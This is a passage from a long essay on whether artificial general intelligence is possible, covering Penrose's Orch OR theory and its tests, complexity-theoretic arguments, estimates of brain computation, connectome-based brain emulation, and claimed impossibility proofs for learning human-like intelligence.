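Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agree with Tegmark about neurons but reply that Orch OR doesn't involve the disturbance he described. It requires the atomic nuclei in tubulin to be displaced by only about their own width, some ten million times less than the 24 nanometres he assumed. They also replace the electric charges in his calculation with the weaker combined field of tubulin's positive and negative charges. With these changes, they estimate that coherence lasts between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They extend this to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds by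 supposing that the cell forms a gel that keeps the surrounding water ordered.

Their complaint that Tegmark tested the wrong model is fair, and much of the difference between the estimates comes from the smaller displacement. But without the gel, their figure is still at least 250 times too short for a collapse every 25 milliseconds. They also criticised how Tegmark's formula depends on temperature, and *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) argues that they made their own mistake about temperature. Both sides calculated their figures rather than measuring them. Orch OR fails at the start if Tegmark is right. Even if his critics are right, and quantum states might last long enough for gravity to matter, that wouldn't show whether the result is computable.

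More recent experiments have measured quantum effects in microtubules outside the body. Ma and Wang describe work in which energy from absorbed light moved about 6.6 nanometres along a microtubule and persisted for about 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is hard to explain without quantum effects. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that two anaesthetics reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. This supports the claim that microtubules have quantum properties that anaesthetics can affect. But a small packet of energy moving between neighbouring molecules is very different from 10¹⁵ proteins sharing one superposition, and Ma and Wang caution that most of this evidence does not come from intact, living brains. Quantum effects alone also would not show that the brain is non-computable, just as their possible role in photosynthesis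 does not show that plants are.

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different quantum process in the brain, which uses the magnetic properties of phosphorus nuclei. In mice, Ma and Wang tested two forms of calcium, only one of which has a magnetic nucleus. Both reversed the effect of a treatment that had deepened anaesthesia, with no significant difference between them, which counts against a role for nuclear magnetism in that effect. Even if Fisher is right, a computer could in principle simulate his process, because it relies on ordinary quantum mechanics.

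### The search for radiation from collapse

Donadi and colleagues looked for evidence of gravity-related collapse outside the brain. They assumed that collapses happen at random, like radioactive decays. Each collapse would push particles slightly, and charged particles give off radiation when pushed. The amount depends on *R*₀, the size over which each nucleus's mass is spread out. Halving *R*₀ makes the radiation eight times stronger. Diósi treats *R*₀ as an unknown for experiments to determine, while Penrose's approach sets it equal to the quantum spread of the nucleus's position, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a cold germanium crystal.

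The experiment used a germanium detector, shielded by lead and copper, in the Gran Sasso laboratory under the Italian Apennines, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. In about 62 days, it recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range. The team expected 506 from known radioactivity. With Penrose's value for *R*₀, their formula predicts more than 100,000 extra events. The data imply that *R*₀ is at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times his value.

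Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the original team, explain that the experiment ruled out only the combination of Diósi's random dynamics with Penrose's value for *R*₀. Some later discussions had mistakenly taken it to refute gravity-related collapse altogether. A newer result from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, raises the minimum value of *R*₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, but it relies on the same dynamics. Penrose has given only an estimate of how long superpositions last, with no equation for how they collapse, so his proposal doesn't predict any radiation. Curceanu and colleagues conclude that his formula for the lifetime remains untested.

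A computer with a source of random numbers could simulate the random collapses that Donadi and colleagues looked for, so finding the radiation would have been a major discovery about gravity but would not have supported Penrose's view of the mind. Penrose has not proposed a law for how collapse selects its result, so no one can yet check whether the process is computable.

### Anaesthetised rats

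If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay their effect. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight male rats. They exposed each rat to the anaesthetic isoflurane in repeated sessions, before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn itself over when placed on its back. After the drug, this took 69 seconds longer on average (p = 0.0016), and seven of the eight rats took longer. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

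The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came after those without it, so the rats might have just got used to isoflurane. The team estimated that this could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four other rats that never received the drug also became 69 seconds slower over about 70 days of sessions. When the team left out eight extreme measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drug's effect was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds they estimated that getting used to isoflurane could explain.

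Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the effect with different drugs. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the laboratory that ran the rat study, calls the mouse results a dramatic confirmation. Microtubules therefore plausibly play some part in anaesthesia, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) presents evidence that isoflurane also works through a receptor unrelated to microtubules.

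None of this requires quantum effects. Microtubules also carry materials around inside cells, and Khan and colleagues accept that disrupting this transport could reduce the activity of neurons classically. They argue that their result still favours Orch OR, because it predicted the effect while classical theories of consciousness made no prediction about microtubules. That is a reasonable point in favour of the theory's biology, but the rat experiment provides no evidence about gravity or collapse, let alone non-computability. The same is true of the other tests of Orch OR that Ma and Wang recommend, which mostly measure how anaesthetics change light signals and vibrations in microtubules. Orch OR could pass all of these tests even if a computer could simulate everything in the brain.

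### Artificial minds that are not digital computers

If Penrose were right, no digital computer could accurately simulate Ana's brain, even with a source of random numbers or an ordinary quantum processor.

Even if the brain does depend on such physics, people might still be able to build an artificial mind. In the last chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose says that his argument doesn't rule out a genuinely intelligent device, provided that it isn't controlled by computation alone. The device would have to use the same physical process that produces awareness in brains. There is no obvious reason why such a device must grow inside an animal.

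The Turing principle might still be true, since its 1997 form doesn't require the universal computer to be equivalent to a Turing machine. If engineers could build a programmable machine that used non-computable collapse, that machine might be universal in the required sense, with abilities no present computer has. We can't say whether the new physics would allow this without knowing what it is.

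Such a device could be an AGI, but it would not prove strong AI right in Searle's sense, because its understanding would depend on its physics and not only on its program. Penrose adds that it is too early to speculate about whether or when anyone could build one, since nobody yet has a theory of the process it would use.

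## Would the program fit on a machine that can be built?

The Turing principle implies that some program can do what Ana's brain does, but it sets no limit on the program's memory or running time. Whether AGI is feasible, as well as physically possible, depends on whether some program can do this with resources that people could obtain.

### A table of every conversation

Ned Block's conversation machine, which looks up each reply in an enormous table, shows how much the principle leaves out. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. Suppose the table has an entry for every possible conversation of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. There are 50,000 choices for the first token, 50,000 for the second, and so on, so the number of entries is

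50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole entry, the table would fill about 10³⁹⁰ universes. Most entries would be gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. If only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations.

The program that uses the table only has to find the conversation so far and print the reply next to it. Since the table is finite, a Turing machine could hold it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. He allows a generous 10²⁰ bits of conversation before the judge decides. A table for every conversation of that length is still finite, so if something prevents computers from passing the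 test, it can't be that the right replies are non-computable.

Penrose had considered such a table in *Shadows of the Mind*, and argued that a computer might give the right mathematical answers by luck, but that this would not explain how people tell true statements from false ones. Aaronson finds this unsatisfying, because Penrose began with a task that people can do and computers can't, and ended by asking what goes on inside the computer. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) takes a view closer to Penrose's, that code which mostly computes, rather than solves anything, is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. That may be right about minds, but the replies would still be computable.

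### Why an efficient program is harder to come by

The table shows that some program exists for any finite list of situations and responses. The existence of an *efficient* program is a much stronger claim. Claims of that kind belong to computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size.

Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so numbers twice as long take four times as many steps. A method whose number of steps grows like *n*², *n*³ or another fixed power of *n* runs in polynomial time, and theorists usually call it efficient. If the number of steps grows exponentially, like 2*ⁿ*, each extra digit doubles it. Faster chips then barely help, because a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more digits in the same time.

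Aaronson's example is a search for mathematical proofs. A program can find any proof that fits into 1,000 bits by checking every string of that length, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, of them. Gödel asked in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann whether a much faster method might exist. If one did, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though the *Entscheidungsproblem* is unsolvable. His question is essentially P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Almost all computer scientists assume that the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

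Aaronson uses this to give Penrose a better argument than the one from Gödel's theorem. Perhaps any program that passed the Turing test would need time, memory or program length that grew exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program could do much better than the giant table. The brain would then be computable, but no computer in the observable universe could simulate it. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and he adds that nobody could hope to prove it at present, when even P versus NP is unsolved.

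Problems that defeat computers, such as factoring large numbers, seem to be hard for people too. People do sometimes notice a pattern that makes a long search unnecessary. People can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, whereas the standard logic-solving programs that Aaronson described in 2011 would spend an exponential number of steps trying arrangements. But this would count against AGI only if someone showed that no efficient program could notice such patterns.

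The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but take exponential effort to find. In that case, a computer could simulate a brain, but nobody could ever write the program.

### Simulating every particle

The laws of physics describe a program too, so the argument for AGI doesn't depend on a lookup table. But if that program tracks every particle exactly, it runs into the same kind of growth.

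A superposition of a particle's two states, 0 and 1, takes two numbers to describe, the weights of the two states, which physicists call amplitudes. Two such particles have four joint states (00, 01, 10 and 11) and so need four amplitudes. Each further particle doubles the number. Thirty particles need about a billion amplitudes, which fit on a laptop, but 300 need

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰,

about twenty billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. For the roughly 10²⁶ particles that Landgrebe and Smith count in a brain, the number of amplitudes would itself have about 3 × 10²⁵ digits.

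A classical computer can save memory by calculating the contributions to a result one at a time, but this takes exponential time. Physicists have good shortcuts for many particular systems, such as those whose particles are weakly entangled, but no known shortcut works for every system. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, relies on the fact that Turing machines can simulate quantum computers, but notes that this holds only if one ignores an exponential overhead.

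A quantum computer avoids the overhead by representing 300 two-state particles with 300 qubits in the same kind of superposition, so it doesn't have to store each amplitude separately. As long as each particle interacts with only a few others at a time, the number of operations grows polynomially with the number of particles. The user can't read off the amplitudes, but each measurement gives a result with the right probability, which is all a simulation of Ana needs.

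But a quantum computer that tracked every particle in her brain would need at least 10²⁶ qubits, far more than anyone has built, and someone would still have to measure the brain's starting state. Exact simulation is therefore useful for showing that a program exists, even though running it that way is hopeless.

### What a 20-watt brain shows

A human brain produces general intelligence with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and about 20 watts of power. General intelligence therefore can't require a lookup table larger than the universe.

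This doesn't quite prove that an efficient *program* exists. The brain might owe its efficiency, as a quantum computer would, to physics that takes a great deal of computation to simulate. This is unlikely if Tegmark is right that quantum superpositions in the brain vanish far too quickly to affect thought. A simulation could then treat each neuron and each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) as a small classical device that takes a fixed number of operations per second to simulate. A brain twice as large would take twice as many operations, so the computation would not grow exponentially. The total would depend on how much detail each device needs.

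### Estimating the computation in a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. Carlsmith tried to estimate the answer in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. He consulted more than thirty experts and considered four methods.

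Carlsmith most trusts the mechanistic method, which counts the operations needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to match its performance. Aaronson estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each passes on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes ten operations, the total is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Changing either assumption by a factor of ten changes the total by the same factor. Carlsmith finds estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

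His functional method takes a part of the nervous system whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computing power needed to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight because nobody fully knows what the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which is that erasing one bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a computer never needs more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed bounds of this kind, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. He only briefly discusses the remaining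 method, which starts from how much information the brain's parts send one another.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. By his figures, a V100 chip, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷. If he is right, a fast enough computer probably already existed in 2020.

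Carlsmith himself raises most of the estimate's weak points. He is a philosopher by training, neuroscientists have no agreed answer, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low numbers. The figures also cover only running a finished program, and training one can take far more computation. One image-recognition system needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but 10¹⁹ to train.

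A computer needs memory as well as speed. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a large brain simulation without enough memory to store the strengths of its synapses, about 10,000 terabytes. According to Carlsmith, his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Memory is also the bottleneck in more recent estimates. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a simplified mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes for the whole brain. One of Nvidia's recent Blackwell Ultra chips is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

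At the same rates, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's range or slightly above it. It would also take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, so holding the model would require between 4,500 and 9,000 of these chips. Companies can build data centres that large. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and communication between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains.

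In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team had to cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a real brain. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. A computer can therefore run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody yet knows what that network should be.

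### Copying a brain

The most direct way to get the right network is to copy a brain's. Engineers would scan a brain, work out from its structure how it behaves, and run the result on a computer. Nobody would have to understand how intelligence works if the copy included everything that matters.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that gives the right outputs *because* it reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate her style well, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, its answer would probably be made up. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

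Their survey covers five animals. The table combines it with results from 2026.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), about 300 neurons | All, in about ten individuals | About half | Some behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing not finished | About 80 per cent of the brain covered | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
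| Fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons in the brain | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Some feeding and grooming responses |
| Mouse, 70 million neurons | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million, in the cortex | Activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human, 86 billion neurons | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients | Brain-sized networks with guessed wiring |

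### Scanning

Researchers map a brain's wiring by preserving the brain chemically after death, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

The largest connectome so far, by number of neurons, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

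The best map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. In a human sample of the same size, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and more than $7 billion, nearly all of it for human proofreading. Asimov Press now suggests it could take about five years and $100 million, assuming researchers can combine three recent advances: a gel that swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve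 it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. At that price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. But nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way, so the figure is a projection.

Storage is another problem. Images of a human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. However, Zanichelli and colleagues note that AI-based compression has reduced such data by a factor of up to 128.

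### From wiring to behaviour

A working model of a brain needs more than a connectome. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong a connection is, whether it excites or inhibits, and how readily each neuron fires. This missing information has held back models of the worm. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later models of its roughly 300 neurons still reproduce only some of its behaviour.

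Researchers record living brains to fill the gap, but no method captures every spike (a single firing of a neuron) from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The methods that cover the most neurons track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires. They often take only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to separate individual spikes in many neurons, and the recordings last only minutes or hours.

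Even a perfect recording might not be enough, because different models can fit the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off with light and measure the effect on others. Sensors also exist for only a few of the hundreds of chemical signals that change how brain circuits respond. Nobody knows how many of these details a faithful copy needs, or whether it must include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

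Physical limits may keep a complete recording of a mammal's brain activity out of reach for the foreseeable future. Researchers can take years to image a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the brain is alive and working. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to activity in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then inferring how mammal neurons behave from their structure alone. The plan is sensible, but it assumes that rules learned from a fly also hold for a human cortex.

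### Running a fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a coarse description of a brain can reproduce some of its activity. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the fly's connectome. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The group inferred from images of the brain which connections excite and which inhibit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, and Asimov Press reports that it matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This partly answers Landgrebe and Smith, since the model leaves out nearly all the physics inside each cell.

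In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and released a video in which the fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A few of the brain model's output neurons signal direction and speed, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into steps. The simulated fly has no hunger and can't learn.

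Two weeks after the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues posted a reply. They connected a simulated worm connectome to the fly's body and trained the combination until it walked. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his fly "is not a full blown copy". The worm experiment shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a correct brain model if training can produce it. It weakens the Berkeley result on feeding less, because that result came from the wiring without any such training.

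Mouse models are larger but rest on less complete data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and elsewhere used Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse cortex, so the model's wiring can't be a copy of any particular mouse's.

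The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, estimates that complete emulations of a fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away and that a human one is "a few decades" away. It predicts that the human emulation would fill an entire data centre. These estimates come from people who work on brain emulation and hope to see it funded. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so more money could change the pace considerably. The fly will be the first serious test, because researchers already have its full wiring diagram and can check a model's predictions against living animals.

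## Can the program be found without copying a brain?

Nobody can yet make the scans and recordings that copying a human brain requires. The alternative is to find an intelligent program some other way, but the argument from the Turing principle gives no method for finding one.

The simplest method is to try every program. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so there are roughly 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, the length of about twelve typed characters. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years, some 3,000 times the age of the universe. An intelligent program is surely much longer than twelve characters, and each extra bit doubles the number of strings to test.

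### Recognising an intelligent program

Trying every program also requires a way to recognise the right one. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no program can do this reliably in every case. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program whose text it is given, whether that program has the property.

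The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program T could tell whether any other program is intelligent, judging only by what it would output. For any program P and any input, we can write a program Q that runs P on that input, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like the simulation of Ana. If P halts, Q gives all of Ana's answers, so Q is intelligent. If P runs forever, Q never answers anything. T's answer about Q would therefore determine whether P halts. No program can determine that in every case, so T can't exist.

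Nobody looking for AGI would write a program like Q. In *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that Rice's theorem makes creativity undecidable in general, but he attributes this to "hypothetical pathological cases". His more practical worry is that finding what creative programs have in common might require comparing very complicated programs that depend on huge amounts of past data, which would be hard even if none of them were pathological.

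A deadline removes the logical difficulty. If every answer must arrive within an hour, the examiner can stop Q and fail it if it hasn't answered by then. A computer can therefore always finish running a finite exam with a time limit. A pass doesn't guarantee that the program will do well on other questions, but employers hire people on the same kind of evidence.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses an argument like Rice's to claim that no computable procedure can fully certify a system as an AGI. He concludes that a system can't safely rely on certifying its own general intelligence as the basis for repeatedly improving itself. Even if he is right, this limits how certain anyone can be that a system is an AGI, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building one. The main obstacle to finding the program is the number of candidates, so any workable method has to skip nearly all of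 them.

### Deutsch on creativity

Deutsch thinks that only an explanation of creativity can narrow the search enough. In "Creative blocks" he contrasts AGI with a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A customer could specify the conversion program with a table of inputs and correct outputs. But a list of acceptable theories would be useless for specifying a program that produces new theories of dark matter, because whoever wrote the list would already have done the creative work. Deutsch concludes that nobody can define an AGI purely by its inputs and outputs.

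David Deutsch argues that more computing power will not produce an AGI unless we understand how one works. He compares expecting to create an AGI without that understanding to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. He also rejects the idea that minds learn by extrapolating from past experience. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, but was not surprised when the first digits changed to 20, because he understood how calendars work.

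The dark-matter example shows that a list of answers can't specify a creative program, but a specification can also be a test. Physicists can judge a theory that is new to them by checking its mathematics and comparing its predictions with observations. Someone could therefore search for programs whose theories survive criticism, without knowing any of those theories beforehand. The search could be extremely slow, because a new theory may take years of observations to test, but that is a practical difficulty rather than the circularity Deutsch describes.

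His essay also gives a reason for optimism. He thinks humans have this kind of creativity and apes don't, so the information that produces it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He found it plausible that only a single idea was missing. This may underestimate the work, because human DNA also builds the vision, memory and control of movement that apes have, and the part unique to humans may be of little use without them.

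### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Machine learning is an attempt to do without the explanation of human thinking that Deutsch wants. Engineers collect examples and let a computer search for a program that fits them. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that this approach cannot feasibly produce human-like intelligence. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

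They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her computer can store a program of at most *K* bits. She has to find a program A of that size that satisfies

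Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B*ₛ* is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction |B*ₛ*| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. She doesn't need to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*.

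Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They argue that it is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in polynomial time, by comparing it with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which.
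2. A result that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 implies that this task is intractable, given standard but unproved assumptions about computational complexity.
3. Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beat a coin, she would know that a perfect program exists. If it didn't, she would know that no program of that size does better than chance.
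5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since no method can do that, she can't have an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.

They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may seem human in casual tests but will behave wrongly in exponentially many situations. They also think building AGI in pieces would not help, because if engineers could efficiently model each mental capacity and efficiently combine the models, they would have an efficient method for the whole problem.

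### Whose behaviour is it?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the step where Ingenia applies her method to the strings and labels. These may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, and the proof assumes that her method works on all such sources. But the method was supposed to work on human behaviour, and it could do that while failing on other sources.

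Human behaviour has patterns that a learning method can use. People who play chess nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences. The hard cases for learning include labels that a cryptographic function has scrambled to make them unpredictable, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that human behaviour resembles such data.

The proof would also rule out things computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that learned to classify them. Nothing in the proof depends on the data coming from people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" and conclude that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. Guerzhoy adds a much easier example, learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above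 or below a certain level. If the proof would make that intractable too, it can't show that learning human behaviour is intractable.

Van Rooij and her co-authors limit their proof to data sources that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy reports that they treat this limit as significant, but he argues that it excludes far too little, because a source that mostly produced strings no person would ever write could easily satisfy it.

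Another way to repair the proof would be to start from the fact that people can carry out algorithms, so some of what they do is as hard to learn as those algorithms. For example, someone might encrypt messages by hand with a secret list of random numbers. No learning method could predict the encrypted messages without the list. But another person couldn't predict them either, so a program that failed to do so wouldn't be less intelligent than people. And if the examples a program learned from included the steps people write down, the algorithm might become much easier to learn.

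Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so real engineers face at least as much difficulty. Perfect data does make the task easier, but having to succeed on every source makes it harder, and they don't show that the first effect outweighs the second. The theorem is therefore about learning in general, and computer scientists already knew that some efficient programs can't be learned efficiently from examples. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI can be learned, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

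### Can anyone model a system that keeps changing?

Landgrebe and Smith have a broader objection, which covers models that people write as well as models that computers learn. They think intelligence is entirely physical, but they argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that computers can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system. They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, responds differently in different contexts, and has no stable set of possible states. Human beings and their societies are both complex systems in this sense.

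Their mathematical argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will get about the same average as 6,000 people who each roll it once.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with. She loses about 5 per cent a round, because √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

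The difference grows quickly. If everyone starts with £100 and plays a hundred rounds, the expected amount is about £13,000 per player, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 pence. A tiny number of very lucky players account for most of the total, so anyone who used the group average to plan her own future would make a serious mistake.

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning makes a related mistake. A learning program tries to minimise its average error on past examples,

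(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*),

where *f*(*xᵢ*) is the program's answer to example *i*, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between them. A low average on past examples tells engineers what to expect in future only if the future examples come from the same distribution. Because people and their surroundings never stop changing, Landgrebe and Smith say, no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

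The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A few lines of code can simulate it. Someone who records the multipliers instead of the money will soon notice that they are always 1.5 or 0.6, each about half the time. The money has no stable long-run average, but the rule behind it never changes, and a learning program could find that rule. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. Their argument then depends on the claim that brains and societies have too few stable patterns for any program to learn to act intelligently, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish this.

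People also have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can nevertheless respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So a finite physical organ can cope with a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. They would reply that a brain doesn't need a model because it isn't a computer, whereas a program is nothing but a model. But a program with rules for learning and responding doesn't have to contain a model of every situation it will ever encounter.

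### "Cannot now" and "cannot ever"

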